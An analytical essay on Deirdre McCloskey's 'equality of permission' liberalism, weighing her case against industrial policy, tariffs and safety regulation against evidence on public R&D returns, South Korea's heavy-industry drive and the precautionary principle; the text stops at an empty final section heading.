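# Deirdre McCloskey's liberalism and her case against state planning of innovation

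## McCloskey and her liberalism of equal permission

Deirdre Nansen McCloskey (born 1942) is an American economist and economic historian. She holds the Isaiah Berlin Chair in Liberal Thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, and is professor emerita at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Her central claim is that the modern world grew rich because a few societies began, in the eighteenth century, to let ordinary people try things without a superior's permission. She concludes that governments should mostly leave adults alone and should not steer the economy towards the industries and inventions that officials favour.

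She came to this view from the left. McCloskey (2020), in *Liberalism Is Adultism*, recalls that she considered herself a socialist at sixteen, after reading the anarchist Pyotr Kropotkin and John Reed's account of the Russian Revolution in a Massachusetts public library. She trained as an economist at Harvard in the 1960s, then taught for twelve years in the economics department of the University of Chicago, the home of American free-market economics. In a 2026 interview at Boise State University, McCloskey said that she kept finding things that neither school could explain. She calls her present approach "humanomics", or economics with the human beings left in.

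Her historical case fills three long books, *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006), *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and *Bourgeois Equality* (2016). Her political books build on them. *Why Liberalism Works* (2019) collects fifty short pieces. *Leave Me Alone and I'll Make You Rich* (2020), with the economist Art Carden, presents the history to general readers, and *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), with Alberto Mingardi, attacks the idea that governments lead innovation. *Liberdade* (2025) gathers about a hundred columns from the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. The University of Chicago Press published *Equality of Permission*, the fullest statement of her politics, in November 2026. Two weeks later, Cato published *No One's in Charge* (McCloskey 2026), which revisits Adam Smith's main ideas with present-day examples for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*.

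### Three rules for a footrace

Equality of permission is the rule that every adult may attempt what she likes, provided she grants others the same permission. The economist Donald Boudreaux, who blogs as DBx (2026), reproduced the key passage from the new book, where McCloskey describes "a general right to do, to venture". She calls the doctrine "true" or "primary" liberalism to distinguish it from the American use of "liberal" for the moderate left. She calls the opposite belief, that government should normally solve social problems, "statism".

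In *Equality of Permission*, a draft essay that shares its title with the later book, McCloskey (2024) explains the rule by comparing life to a footrace. Under equality of outcome the runners finish together, and under equality of opportunity they start from the same line. Under equality of permission anyone may enter, from wherever she stands, and nobody may put obstacles in her lane.

McCloskey makes the old objection that equal outcomes weaken incentives. If brain surgeons earned the same as street sweepers, too few people would train as surgeons, and those who could live off others' work would do so. She argues that sharing everything can work among families and friends, because they love and watch one another, but not in a nation of millions.

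Equal opportunity is harder for McCloskey to argue against, since many classical liberals endorse it. She argues that nobody could bring it about. A child from South Sudan would have to emigrate to Paris to start life with a French child's opportunities, and money is only part of the difference. She thinks Michelle Obama, born to careful parents of modest means, had a far better start than Donald Trump, born to rich and foolish ones. Equalizing opportunity would mean either holding the lucky back or fully compensating others for such differences, which she asserts, without giving the calculation, would cost more than the world's entire income.

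These arguments count against perfect equality of opportunity, which few people demand. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, interviewing McCloskey in July 2026, put the more usual position that a society can abolish arbitrary masters and also make sure that an eight-year-old learns to read when her parents will not pay. McCloskey had partly answered this in her 2024 essay. She argues there that schooling cannot come close to giving everyone an equal start. She also argues that the usual reason for funding it, that an ignorant citizenry harms everyone else, could justify state action on almost anything, because almost everything people do affects others. Yet in the same essay she asks that every state policy pass a cost-benefit test, which would limit state action because it could approve elementary schools and reject much else.

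Equality of permission requires more than equality before the law. A law that forbids everyone to open a shop treats all citizens alike, but McCloskey wants permissions to be wide as well as equal. The publisher's summary of *Equality of Permission* quotes her as asking for "equality before the law and equality of political and economic permissions". Her Cato colleague Ian Vásquez (2026), in *McCloskey y la igualdad de permisos*, describes it as each person's equal liberty to pursue a plan of life, free of arbitrary restrictions and of privileges for favoured groups.

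### Where permission stops

McCloskey has worded the limit on this permission in several ways. In the 2020 essay, she writes of the delight of pursuing "your own projects harmless to others", such as knitting and model railways. She adds that liberty ends at the neighbour's nose, and that a person who refuses a mask during an epidemic has misunderstood liberty. In *A Libertarian Is the Only Real Egalitarian*, McCloskey (2022) speaks of letting people do as they want "so long as they didn't hurt others", and of acting without force or fraud. The earliest and narrowest version is in *Fukuyama Was Correct*, where McCloskey (2019) allows any project that does not use physical coercion, one's own or the state's, to forbid other people's projects.

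These wordings set different limits. A factory whose smoke sickens the next street hurts people without defrauding anyone or forbidding anyone's project. In the mask example, an unmasked stranger usually infects no one, yet McCloskey places him beyond the limit. She therefore accepts that imposing a risk can count as harm, but she does not explain how likely or how grave the harm must be.

She is firmer about what coercion means, limiting it to physical force or the threat of it. An employer who can dismiss a worker is not a master in her sense, since the worker may leave, and she calls "wage slavery" a category mistake. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in separating negative liberty, the absence of coercion by other people, from positive liberty, the means to do what one wants. English, she remarks, already has a word for the latter, "wealth". *McCloskey's Brief Against Antiliberalism*,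 a review of her 2019 book in Law & Liberty, calls it arbitrary to count only physical interference and points out that she praises the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids owners to turn customers away because of race. McCloskey defends the boundary on practical grounds, arguing that once emotional pain counts as cruelty, anyone who dislikes an argument can claim to be its victim. That is a fair reason for caution about speech, but it does not explain her support for the Act.

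### How large was the Great Enrichment?

McCloskey bases her politics on the unprecedented growth in real income per person since about 1800, which she calls the Great Enrichment. She often puts the increase at 3,000 percent, but her figures are for different populations.

| Her figure | Population and period | Rise | Where she gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 or $3 a day to $33 | World average, pre-industrial times to 2019 | 1,000 to 1,550% | McCloskey, 2019 article |
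| $2 a day to $45 | World average, 1800 to 2022 | 2,150% | McCloskey, 2022 essay |
| $2 a day to $50 | World average, 1800 to 2026 | 2,400% | McCloskey, Boise State interview |
| "2,500 or 3,000 percent" | World average, over the liberal era | as stated | McCloskey, 2024 draft |
| 3,000% | World average since 1776 | as stated | McCloskey, website, on *Liberdade* |
| 3,000% | The poorest people, 1800 to 2019 | as stated | McCloskey, 2019 article |
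| 16½-fold to 50-fold | Countries that are now rich, since 1800 | 1,550 to 4,900% | McCloskey, 2019 article |

A rise from $2 to $50 is a 25-fold increase, or 2,400 percent, while a 3,000 percent rise would end at $62. The 3,000 percent figure fits the United States better, for which Law & Liberty's reviewer gives a 30-fold increase since 1800. Her world average also climbs from $33 to $50 between 2019 and 2026, about 6 percent a year, which is much too fast for a quantity she expects to double once in a long generation. Different price bases probably account for most of that. The daily figures are best read as illustrative round numbers. Correcting them does not undermine her argument, because a 25-fold rise needs explaining as much as a 31-fold one.

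### Why she credits liberty

McCloskey starts from the fact that growth did not stop. The classic Industrial Revolution, from 1760 to 1860, only doubled British income per person. Earlier societies, such as northern Italy in the fifteenth century, had managed something similar before sinking back to two or three dollars a day. A good explanation must therefore rest on something that was new around 1800 and kept working.

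She told Mounk that the familiar explanations from left and right are essentially the same, because in both, accumulated capital made the modern world. In the left's version, employers and empires exploited workers and slaves and invested the surplus, while in the right's, thrifty capitalists invested their savings. Her historical objection is that people have always invested: they terraced hillsides for rice, the Romans built roads, and medieval peasants held back a large share of each harvest for seed.

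The economic objection is that capital has diminishing returns, just as a second car is pleasant but a fourth is a burden. In a standard textbook model, if output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, which is roughly what the usual estimates imply, capital alone could raise output 25-fold only by growing more than 15,000-fold. Innovation therefore had to make each machine far more productive. The argument is sound, but investment was still necessary, because somebody had to pay for the new looms and railways. On exploitation, McCloskey also argues in a 2022 essay listed on her website that Black Americans would have created far more wealth free than enslaved, so slavery held American growth back.

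McCloskey attributes the explosion of innovation to a change in ideas, first in Holland, then in Britain, above all Scotland, and in the North American colonies. Inherited rank lost some of its authority, so more people could "have a go", as she likes to put it. Merchants and inventors, whom earlier societies had looked down on, gained respect. She admits that this permission spread slowly. Britain abolished slavery in its empire only in 1833, and women waited much longer.

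Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, agrees with McCloskey that ideas mattered most but gives science the main role. McCloskey replies that science contributed little to the important inventions before the late nineteenth century. Labourers dug most British canals by hand, and laboratories contributed nothing to reinforced concrete or better roads. Even in 1850 most British manufacturing ran on handicraft or water power, so the steam engine, which did draw on some physics, is not enough to support Mokyr's view. Mounk suggested a broader reading, in which science means a new habit of experiment that also reached builders and tinkerers. McCloskey rejected this too, saying that people have always experimented. Her examples were French cooking and the medieval English farmers about whom she has just finished a long book.

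Her facts about canals and steam weaken the narrow version of the scientific explanation. The broad version is harder to dismiss, because an ancient habit can still become far more common, as she says liberty did. She also grants that many innovations now come from science, so her case against Mokyr is limited to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

China is an awkward example for McCloskey because it grew faster than any liberal country while ruled by a party that jails its critics. She answers that China first borrowed devices that free societies had invented, that the party itself declared money-making glorious after 1978, and that Chinese engineers now innovate in fields where they may argue freely about technology. This is plausible, but if any field counts as free because it is inventive, no evidence could refute the theory. It needs a measure of permission that doesn't depend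 on the results.

### Innovism and the Bourgeois Deal

McCloskey dislikes the word "capitalism" because she does not think capital was what made economies grow. She proposes "innovism", for an economy driven by new ideas that customers accept or reject. The bargain behind it is the Bourgeois Deal, in which society lets an innovator try something and keep the profit if customers like it. The profit attracts imitators, their competition drives prices down, and in what McCloskey calls the third act, the poor get the car or the smartphone cheaply. A reviewer for the Cato Institute reports her estimate that innovators keep only 2 percent of the social gain, with the other 98 percent going to everyone else.

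The deal works only while rivals can enter, which is why she objects so strongly to licences and other legal protections for existing firms. It also has losers, and Law & Liberty's reviewer argues that she is too calm about them. Each consumer gains a little from cheaper goods, the reviewer says, but a worker whose trade disappears may lose nearly everything, and the resulting anger can turn politics against markets. At Boise State, McCloskey said that about one American job in seven disappears every year and that people move and adjust. The figure shows that turnover is normal but doesn't measure how displaced workers fare afterwards.

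### A humble liberalism and its small state

McCloskey doubts that rulers and experts know enough to direct other people's work. She likes to quote Smith's remark that "no human wisdom or knowledge" would suffice to direct the industry of private people, and she builds her case against planners on it. She has more confidence in ordinary adults, and calls her doctrine "adultism". In her view, people need not be brilliant as long as they know their own affairs better than an official does and can stop when a venture fails. She trusts them less as voters, because a bad choice has almost no effect on the individual who makes it. She is uneasy about recent elections, according to a review at Econlib, but rejects giving the educated more votes. She is still confident in her own views, and said "They're wrong, and I'm right" to her Boise interviewer about most economists, who she thinks favour too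 large a state.

McCloskey accepts a small state and is not an anarchist. The "little state" she describes in the 2024 draft holds the monopoly of force, deters foreign armies, and stops theft and pollution where prudence and lawsuits cannot. She also allows it "some few safety regulations" and a very small number of other corrections for harm to third parties, each subject to a test of costs and results. She estimates that the public works and institutions Smith approved of cost about 5 percent of national output in 1776, compared with roughly 50 percent for a modern state.

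McCloskey has grown more wary of state help for the poor. Around the time of the 2019 book she endorsed a safety net outright. In an interview quoted at Econlib she favoured "a clean transfer of money" to the very poor in distress, along with public money for nursery schools. The book accepted tax-funded school vouchers and disaster relief, which the Cato reviewer complained was too much government. In 2022 she still wrote that a society "can and should" help the disadvantaged, but warned that rulers divert the money. In July 2026 she told Mounk that she had believed in the safety net earlier in life but had become "slowly convinced that it has grave dangers". Her main reason is corruption. She argues that programmes politicians defend in the name of the poor end up serving organised interests, such as rich farmers and the drug companies, which by her count keep 1,500 lobbyists in Washington.

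She still supports some public help. In the same conversation she said that she would be happy with "a ten percent government that really did help poor people" and protected the country. By ten percent she means the share of national income passing through the state, which she puts at 55 percent in France. She offered no budget to show what the ten percent would buy. A spending share is also a poor guide to how much a state forbids, because a rule that closes a trade to newcomers costs the treasury almost nothing. She addresses rules separately in the 2024 draft, where she would burn 99 percent of the federal code.

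## Her case against industrial policy and tariffs

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift resources towards chosen industries or technologies, usually through subsidies, cheap loans or tariffs. McCloskey opposes nearly all of it. She argues that officials cannot know enough to choose well and that anyone who could foresee the winners would already be rich. She adds that public ventures lack the discipline that customers impose on private ones, and that subsidies attract lobbyists.

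### Knowledge and forecasts

In a passage from *Why Liberalism Works*, reprinted as a *Quotation of the Day* on Boudreaux's blog Cafe Hayek, McCloskey writes that an economy becomes harder to plan as it grows more complex, specialised and inventive. A central planner, "however wise and good", cannot know the economy's trillions of preferences and plans. She allows that a household might be plannable, but doubts that anyone who has lived long would be confident even of that.

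The knowledge argument is a strong objection to centrally planning a whole economy, but industrial policy requires less knowledge. A ministry that lends cheaply to shipyards only has to know that they will do more good with the money than its other possible users. Boudreaux raises this narrower question in a comment at Cafe Hayek when he asks how officials would know enough to outperform competitive markets. They might know enough in some cases and not in others, so the argument cannot settle the matter without evidence.

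In *Bettering Humanomics* (2021), in a passage Cafe Hayek reprints, McCloskey tests whether social engineers have the knowledge they need by asking, "why aren't they rich?" She argues that anyone who could predict the economy would necessarily earn unusual profits, and she challenges readers to name the economist who predicted the internet, the shipping container or the steam engine.

Suppose that capital costs 7 percent a year and an official claims to know that a battery factory will earn 15 percent. If he is right, he could borrow $10 million, invest it in the factory and keep $800,000 a year after paying the interest. The factory would need no subsidy, because anyone who shared his knowledge would finance it. If he would rather risk the taxpayers' money than his own, he probably doesn't know what the factory will earn. Conflict-of-interest rules do bar many officials from such investments,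 and a bank may not believe a correct forecast. But if he publishes his forecast, these obstacles won't stop every reader from investing, so a public forecast that no investor acts on is weak grounds for a subsidy.

The reasoning fails when most of the gain goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a project returns 5 percent to its owner but 20 percent to society, because other firms copy what it discovers. If capital costs 7 percent, every $100 invested costs the owner $2 a year and leaves society $13 better off. An official who predicted these returns perfectly could not profit from the project, and private investors would stay away. McCloskey's own history suggests that such large gaps are common. If innovators keep only 2 percent of the social gain, as she estimates, some worthwhile ideas will not earn them enough to cover the cost of capital.

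Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. In another passage at Cafe Hayek, McCloskey answers that "Externalities do not imply that a government can do better". Somebody still has to find the projects with the 20 percent return, and officials may be bad at finding them. In a 2018 paper listed on her website, McCloskey complains that economists keep naming market imperfections without measuring whether they are large enough to matter. It is fair to ask for such measurements, and relevant ones now exist for public research and South Korean industry.

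### Customers and lobbyists

McCloskey and Mingardi add an argument about customers in their book. In a 2020 draft excerpted at Cafe Hayek, they write that banks and investment funds examine each borrower because they face a daily market test of their own competence. Incompetent bankers go bankrupt, mostly at their own and their investors' expense. The state "does not go out of business" when customers stay away, they write in a passage at Cafe Hayek. Cuba's state shops, for example, stay open even though they are mostly empty.

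The economist Mariana Mazzucato, the main target of that book, thinks governments should expect failures, as venture capitalists do. She points out that the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $465 million loan to the carmaker Tesla, which went well, and a loan of similar size to the solar company Solyndra, which went very badly. The comparison with venture capital is only partly right, because a fund that loses money on its whole portfolio will struggle to raise another, whereas a ministry can go back to the taxpayer. Still, Solyndra did close, so public money does not always keep a failed company alive.

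In the draft, as Cafe Hayek reports, McCloskey and Mingardi also ridicule the hope that a "Ministry of Innovation" would hand out money without being swayed by politics. McCloskey writes, in a line the Cato Institute reviewer quotes, that a large government is "well worth capturing". A $100 million subsidy costs each of 100 million taxpayers one dollar, which is not worth a trip to Washington, but the firm that receives it can profitably spend millions on persuasion. Innovators come to seek political favors too. McCloskey notes that Uber and Lyft, after breaking the taxi monopolies, joined the taxi owners in seeking limits on the number of cars.

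Lobbying also distorts defence and other things McCloskey wants the state to do, so it is not enough reason on its own to reject a policy. It is a strong objection to grants that officials award firm by firm, and a weaker one to support open to everyone on the same terms.

### The dispute over the iPhone

Mazzucato, who teaches at University College London, argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often take the early risks in new technology. Her best-known example is the iPhone. She says public money went into the internet, satellite positioning (GPS), the touch screen and the voice assistant Siri, which Apple then combined. She thinks companies now take the rewards of risks the public bears, and concludes that governments should set large goals, or "missions", invest in them and keep a share of the profits.

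McCloskey and Mingardi (2020), in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, reply that the modern economy came from "human ingenuity emancipated from the bottom up". They do not deny that public money was present. In a summary for the American Institute for Economic Research, they describe GPS as a military system for locating forces, which private firms had to adapt massively before it was useful in a phone. The US National Science Foundation gave a fellowship to the young researcher who later invented the modern touch screen, but McCloskey and Mingardi credit the invention to his creativity in a free society. They argue that Mazzucato mistakenly treats every link in a supply chain as indispensable, which would imply that the city that built the road outside Google's office caused the search engine.

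Mingardi had already objected, in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, that Mazzucato's definition of industrial policy includes the unintended consequences of government action. The officers who commissioned GPS, for example, were not trying to improve the telephone.

Mazzucato had answered similar objections from other critics in *One swallow does not a summer make*, an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. She notes that her chapter is called "The State behind the iPhone" and agrees that the government was not solely responsible for the device, adding, "Neither is Apple." She also says that public support went well beyond basic research, to applied research, early finance for companies and government purchasing. In *Economics Agitator*, a profile for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Simison (2020) reports that Mazzucato rejects the charge of central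 planning. Mazzucato cites GPS and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that a state can pursue risky ideas long before they have a commercial use.

The two sides disagree less about the history than about what would have happened without the public money. McCloskey and Mingardi are right that the state can contribute to an innovation without being indispensable to it. But they don't show that a private substitute for GPS would have arrived as soon or as cheaply, and a satellite signal that anyone can receive free is the kind of project that benefits society far more than its owner. Mazzucato's argument is weak on whether the state should direct innovation. If the civilian uses of GPS were accidental, they support generous public research more than they support missions chosen by ministers. Sanders, Stam and Thurik (2024) likewise write of "largely unanticipated spin-off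 innovations", whose value depends on whether people can act on them.

### What public research earned

Stories about a single phone can't show how much public research is worth on average. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) estimated this for the United States in *The Returns to Government R&D*. Because Congress may change research budgets for reasons that also affect the economy, they looked for changes that were largely unexpected and had no obvious link to economic conditions. They identified these by studying the history of each significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies and by using statistical controls. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021.

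Government spending on non-defence research raised business productivity, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. A 1 percent rise in the stock of government research capital eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. After allowing for the roads, schools and other public works that tended to follow, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140 to 210 percent a year. As a rough check, non-defence research capital averaged 3.9 percent of national output, so a 1 percent rise in it equals 0.039 percent of output. They estimate that such a rise directly raises output by about 0.06 percent. Each extra dollar of research capital therefore yields about $1.54 of extra output a year, a return of about 154 percent.

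The return is uncertain because the effects take a decade to appear and a few large budget swings, especially at NASA, account for most of the extra money. But even a return a tenth as large would exceed the 7 percent cost of capital used above. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that fully funding the research increases in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

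These findings are a problem for McCloskey's forecasting argument, since private investors left very large social returns unclaimed. They weaken her argument about knowledge less, because an agency that funds research need not predict which products will succeed, and scientists at universities and companies do most of the research. The results also don't vindicate Mazzucato's favourite cases, because GPS and DARPA were military and the estimates for defence research are too imprecise to support any conclusion.

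McCloskey partly concedes the point about research. In her magazine column *Quit Worrying and Learn to Love Trade With China*, she argues that an invention, once made, should be free for all to use, because one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. She grants that "somehow the research needs to be funded" and calls this a dilemma with "no snappy solution", though she thinks economists would settle for a patent of about ten years. Weak patents spread knowledge faster but leave the inventor with less of the gain, which strengthens the case for public funding.

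### South Korea's heavy industries

Research grants are a mild form of state direction. South Korea went much further between 1973 and 1979, when President Park Chung-hee's government promoted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its main tool was subsidised credit. Half of all domestic lending consisted of "policy loans", at interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below the benchmark.

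Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, measured the results by comparing the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing each year from 1967 to 1986. If the two groups had been developing similarly before 1973, a gap that opened afterwards probably reflects the policy. As a check, he also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad. Output in the targeted industries rose by more than 100 percent relative to the others, and labour productivity by more than 15 percent. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage, meaning that Korea specialised in exporting their goods. Manufacturers that bought from the targeted industries expanded too, and many of the gains lasted after the programme ended.

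In 1969 the World Bank helped to block a Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The officials who ignored that conclusion did well, though McCloskey could cite it as another failed forecast by experts. The officials' task was easier than predicting the steam engine because they could copy Japan, which had built up the same industries a few years earlier, while a country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy.

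Lane's figures show that the chosen industries grew, but not that the subsidies earned a return. He finds no sign that the drive crowded out investment elsewhere, which removes one serious worry, but a full accounting would also include what savers and taxpayers paid. Park had also seized autocratic powers in late 1972, shortly before the programme began, and no liberal would accept autocracy in exchange for industrial growth.

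South Korea is hard to reconcile with McCloskey's view of development. In a passage from *Why Liberalism Works* posted at Cafe Hayek, she faults Brazil and South Africa for "governmental capital accumulation, exports as growth, and coerced import substitution". She says that "every one" of the successful countries since the seventeenth-century Netherlands has embraced liberalism instead. Yet South Korea's government directed capital and pushed exports, and the country became rich. McCloskey could fairly reply that Korean growth began earlier, under export incentives that applied to every industry alike, and that exporters must satisfy foreign customers who owe them no favours. She would then keep her argument about customers but give up the claim that state direction always fails.

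Korea is one case, chosen because it went well. Réka Juhász, Lane and Dani Rodrik surveyed the wider research in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*. They conclude that recent studies, which are better at separating cause from coincidence, are generally more favourable to industrial policy than older ones, and that results depend heavily on the setting. McCloskey's blanket rejection is therefore too strong, although a government cannot tell from a favourable average which industry to support next.

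### Tariffs as theft

McCloskey regards tariffs as a moral wrong as well as an economic mistake. In a 2020 interview excerpted on her website, she calls protection "a scheme for one group to steal from another", with car workers stealing from car buyers. She said Joe Biden understood this no better than most people. In *Why Liberalism Works*, as Cafe Hayek quotes it, she compares the term "protection" to the Mafia's use of the word and describes the policy as a tax on firms that sell cheap goods to the poor.

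Suppose a country puts a tariff of 2 on each imported unit of a product, and the world price stays the same. The domestic price rises by 2. Domestic output rises from 40 to 50 and purchases fall from 100 to 90, so imports fall from 60 to 40.

| Group | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 2 × 90 on what they still buy, plus 10 on the purchases they give up | −190 |
| Home producers | 2 × 40 on what they already made, plus 10 on their extra output | +90 |
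| Treasury | 2 × 40 on the remaining imports | +80 |
| Whole country | −190 + 90 + 80 | −20 |

Both losses of 10 are based on averages. Buyers valued the ten units they give up at between 0 and 2 more than the old price, so they lose about 1 on each, or 10 in total. The ten extra units made at home cost between 0 and 2 more than imports, so the country wastes about 1 on each, or another 10, and producers make a profit of about 1 on each.

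Most of the 190 changes hands and only 20 disappears, so the example supports McCloskey's complaint about unfair transfers better than it supports any claim that tariffs ruin countries. Every tax-funded benefit also takes from one group to help another, and McCloskey would accept a small state that really helped the poor, so her charge of theft has to rest on the method of transfer. A tariff uses force to stop a willing foreigner from selling to a willing buyer, and it rewards a group for its political influence, regardless of need.

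The example also leaves out learning. Defenders of temporary tariffs argue that a new industry may become efficient if it survives its early years. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a tariff that wastes 20 a year for ten years would have to produce a gain of about 19 every year after that to break even. Korean steel suggests such gains are possible, though cheap credit did more than tariffs to build it.

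Latin American governments tried a broader version, import substitution, which used trade barriers to replace foreign goods with domestic ones. McCloskey said in 2020 that it "ruined Latin American economies for decades". That overstates the harm in Brazil, which grew fast behind high tariffs before the debt crisis of the 1980s. But firms selling to domestic customers with few alternatives faced less competition than Korea's exporters.

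McCloskey's column on China is scathing about Donald Trump's first-term trade policy. She compares America's trade deficit with China to a shopper's deficit with the grocer, who gets cash and hands over food. She argues that worrying about the deficit is silly because the national balance only adds up voluntary deals between individuals, and that American consumers benefit if China subsidises its exports or copies American ideas. The grocer comparison shows that a deficit with one country is not a loss in itself. But the "Great Trump-Xi Depression" she told readers to expect never came.

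### China and national security

McCloskey applies the same reasoning to Chinese electric cars. She told Mounk in July 2026 that America and Europe should let them in, and that doing so "would be true liberalism". When Mounk asked how an unfree country could lead in such fields, she said Chinese engineers are free to argue about technology, and that China has no special model and simply adopted capitalism. She said people could open a shop or start a factory if they paid off the local party official, and some 200 million moved from the interior to work on the coast. She thinks China is now freer than Britain or America in some respects, notably in putting up buildings. But she stressed that its income per person is still only about the world average, and she expects President Xi Jinping to hold the country back.

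She offers this as support for her claim to Folguera (2026), in *Deirdre McCloskey desmonta los mitos de la izquierda*, that free people innovate and slaves do not. Economic freedom probably does explain much of China's growth. But Beijing also subsidised electric cars for years, which McCloskey's account to Mounk leaves out. The subsidies may have wasted Chinese taxpayers' money even though the cars are good, but the success of a subsidised industry is weak evidence for leaving innovation alone.

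McCloskey does not answer the national-security case for protection in these writings. A government may accept more expensive steel or batteries at home because it fears a hostile supplier would cut it off in a war. She does not mention this danger in her China column, and she did not raise it when she recommended Chinese cars to Mounk. She came closest in a May 2020 interview about the pandemic, where she dismissed talk of "shortening supply chains" and predicted that businesspeople would devise better insurance against future plagues than governments could.

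Businesses have reason to guard against their own losses, for instance by holding stocks or finding a second supplier, but much less reason to guard against defeat in war, which would harm everyone. South Korea chose heavy industry largely for its defence, after President Richard Nixon said in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. Smith defended Britain's Navigation Acts, which favoured British ships, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. McCloskey accepts that the state must protect the country, so she could allow a similar exception. Her warning about lobbyists would still fully apply, because they can call almost any industry vital.

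## Safety regulation and the precautionary principle

McCloskey accepts a few safety rules but thinks most safety regulation protects established firms better than it protects the public. She would rather rely on adults' prudence, private certifiers, lawsuits and insurance. These work well against many dangers, but badly against harms that spread, stay hidden or last for generations.

### Licences, medicines and seat belts

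McCloskey's case is easiest to make against occupational licensing, which makes it illegal to practise a trade without official approval. According to the summary of her 2019 book *Why Liberalism Works* on Pedro Doria's wiki, she groups licences with tariffs because both keep newcomers out. The evidence mostly supports her. In 2015 Barack Obama's White House reported that more than a quarter of American workers needed a licence, that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, and that most studies found no gain in quality.

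McCloskey makes a similar complaint about workplace safety laws in her 2024 draft, saying that big companies welcome them because they have big legal departments and their small rivals don't. She cites a newspaper's count of 12,000 rules for a single apple orchard, many of them about ladders. The count shows how much an orchard owner has to read, but not which ladder rules prevent enough falls to justify their cost.

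The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, McCloskey grants that the agency's head may be intelligent and decent, but argues that such a person can still be too cautious, because delay harms patients rather than the regulator.

McCloskey is less hostile to environmental limits. She accepts that air pollution and global warming can justify intelligent government action, and one chapter of the 2019 book is called "Do Worry About the Environment, but Prudently". In the 2024 draft, she includes sparks thrown by railways onto wheat fields among the harms a small state may have to stop. She does not say in that draft how a state should treat a pollutant whose effects are still uncertain.

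McCloskey offers the seat belt as an example of safety without compulsion. Volvo patented it in 1959 and let other carmakers copy it, and she says people came to buckle up mainly out of prudence. She also says the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader opposed belts and insisted on air bags. This history is largely wrong. Nader campaigned for belts in the 1960s, and the US government required them in new cars from 1968. Only about one American in seven wore one in the early 1980s, before New York passed the first state law requiring people to do so in 1984. By 1990, when most states had such laws, about half did. She is right that belts save far more lives than air bags, but few people wore them out of prudence alone.

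She also distrusts alarm, and quotes the journalist H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with "an endless series of hobgoblins, most of them imaginary", so that people will demand to be led to safety. The preface to the 2019 book makes the same argument, though without claiming that every fear is imaginary. Politicians' motive to frighten people is a good reason to check an official warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Companies have just as strong a motive to play down a danger, as cigarette makers did for decades.

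### What she would use instead

McCloskey argues that private certifiers could make medicines and air travel just as safe without "the cudgel of the state". A private laboratory tests a product and sells its approval, and it loses business if its mark proves worthless. Underwriters Laboratories has tested American electrical goods in roughly this way since the 1890s.

For medicines, the best evidence comes from off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. The economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, who run a website critical of the agency, compare this lightly regulated market with the official one in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*. Doctors manage without an official ruling on each use. But the drugs have already passed the FDA's safety tests, so the comparison is more relevant to the agency's effectiveness requirements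 than to its safety requirements.

Certifiers can also fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Even an honest certificate helps only people who can choose whether to buy, so it doesn't help someone living downwind of a chemical plant.

McCloskey would rely first on tort law to address harm to outsiders, since it lets victims sue for damages. Tort law fails when the damage exceeds what the culprit owns. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but victims can collect at most $50 million, so the expected cost to the owners is $500,000. A law requiring full insurance would narrow the gap, because the insurer would charge for the risk or demand a safer plant.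 McCloskey does not say whether she would support such a law, or who should pay when an insurer cannot.

McCloskey also relies on ethics. In her 2020 essay, she argues that institutions are useless without ethical people, and notes that even the Soviet constitutions promised free speech. A manufacturer with a conscience will test more carefully than the law requires, but even an honest manufacturer cannot know about a danger that nobody has discovered.

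### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which possible serious harm can justify restricting an activity before the harm is proven. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. They agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

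The strong form of the precautionary principle, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), shifts the burden of proof to those who create potential risks, even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Critics define it more harshly. Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) describes it as a rule that innovators must prove their inventions will cause no harm or disruption at all. No inventor could meet that standard, since even the bicycle hurt people and disrupted the horse trade.

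Neither McCloskey's 2020 essay nor her 2024 draft mentions the precautionary principle. Her general rule, as reported in Pedro Doria's wiki, is that anyone who wants to coerce peaceful people must justify it, which is close to the opposite of the principle's strong form. The weak form is easier for her to accept, because a government could meet her burden of proof with good evidence of a risk and a measure that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

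The opposite approach is usually called permissionless innovation, a term the policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. He would let people try new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson defends a similar approach, arguing that the general law of contract, tort and crime can handle most new inventions, because "Fraud is still fraud." He warns that special rules favour big companies, and cites a Mississippi law requiring social networks to check their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state rather than comply. Thierer accepts precaution where the threatened harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the practical dispute is about which technologies pose such a threat.

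### What caution costs

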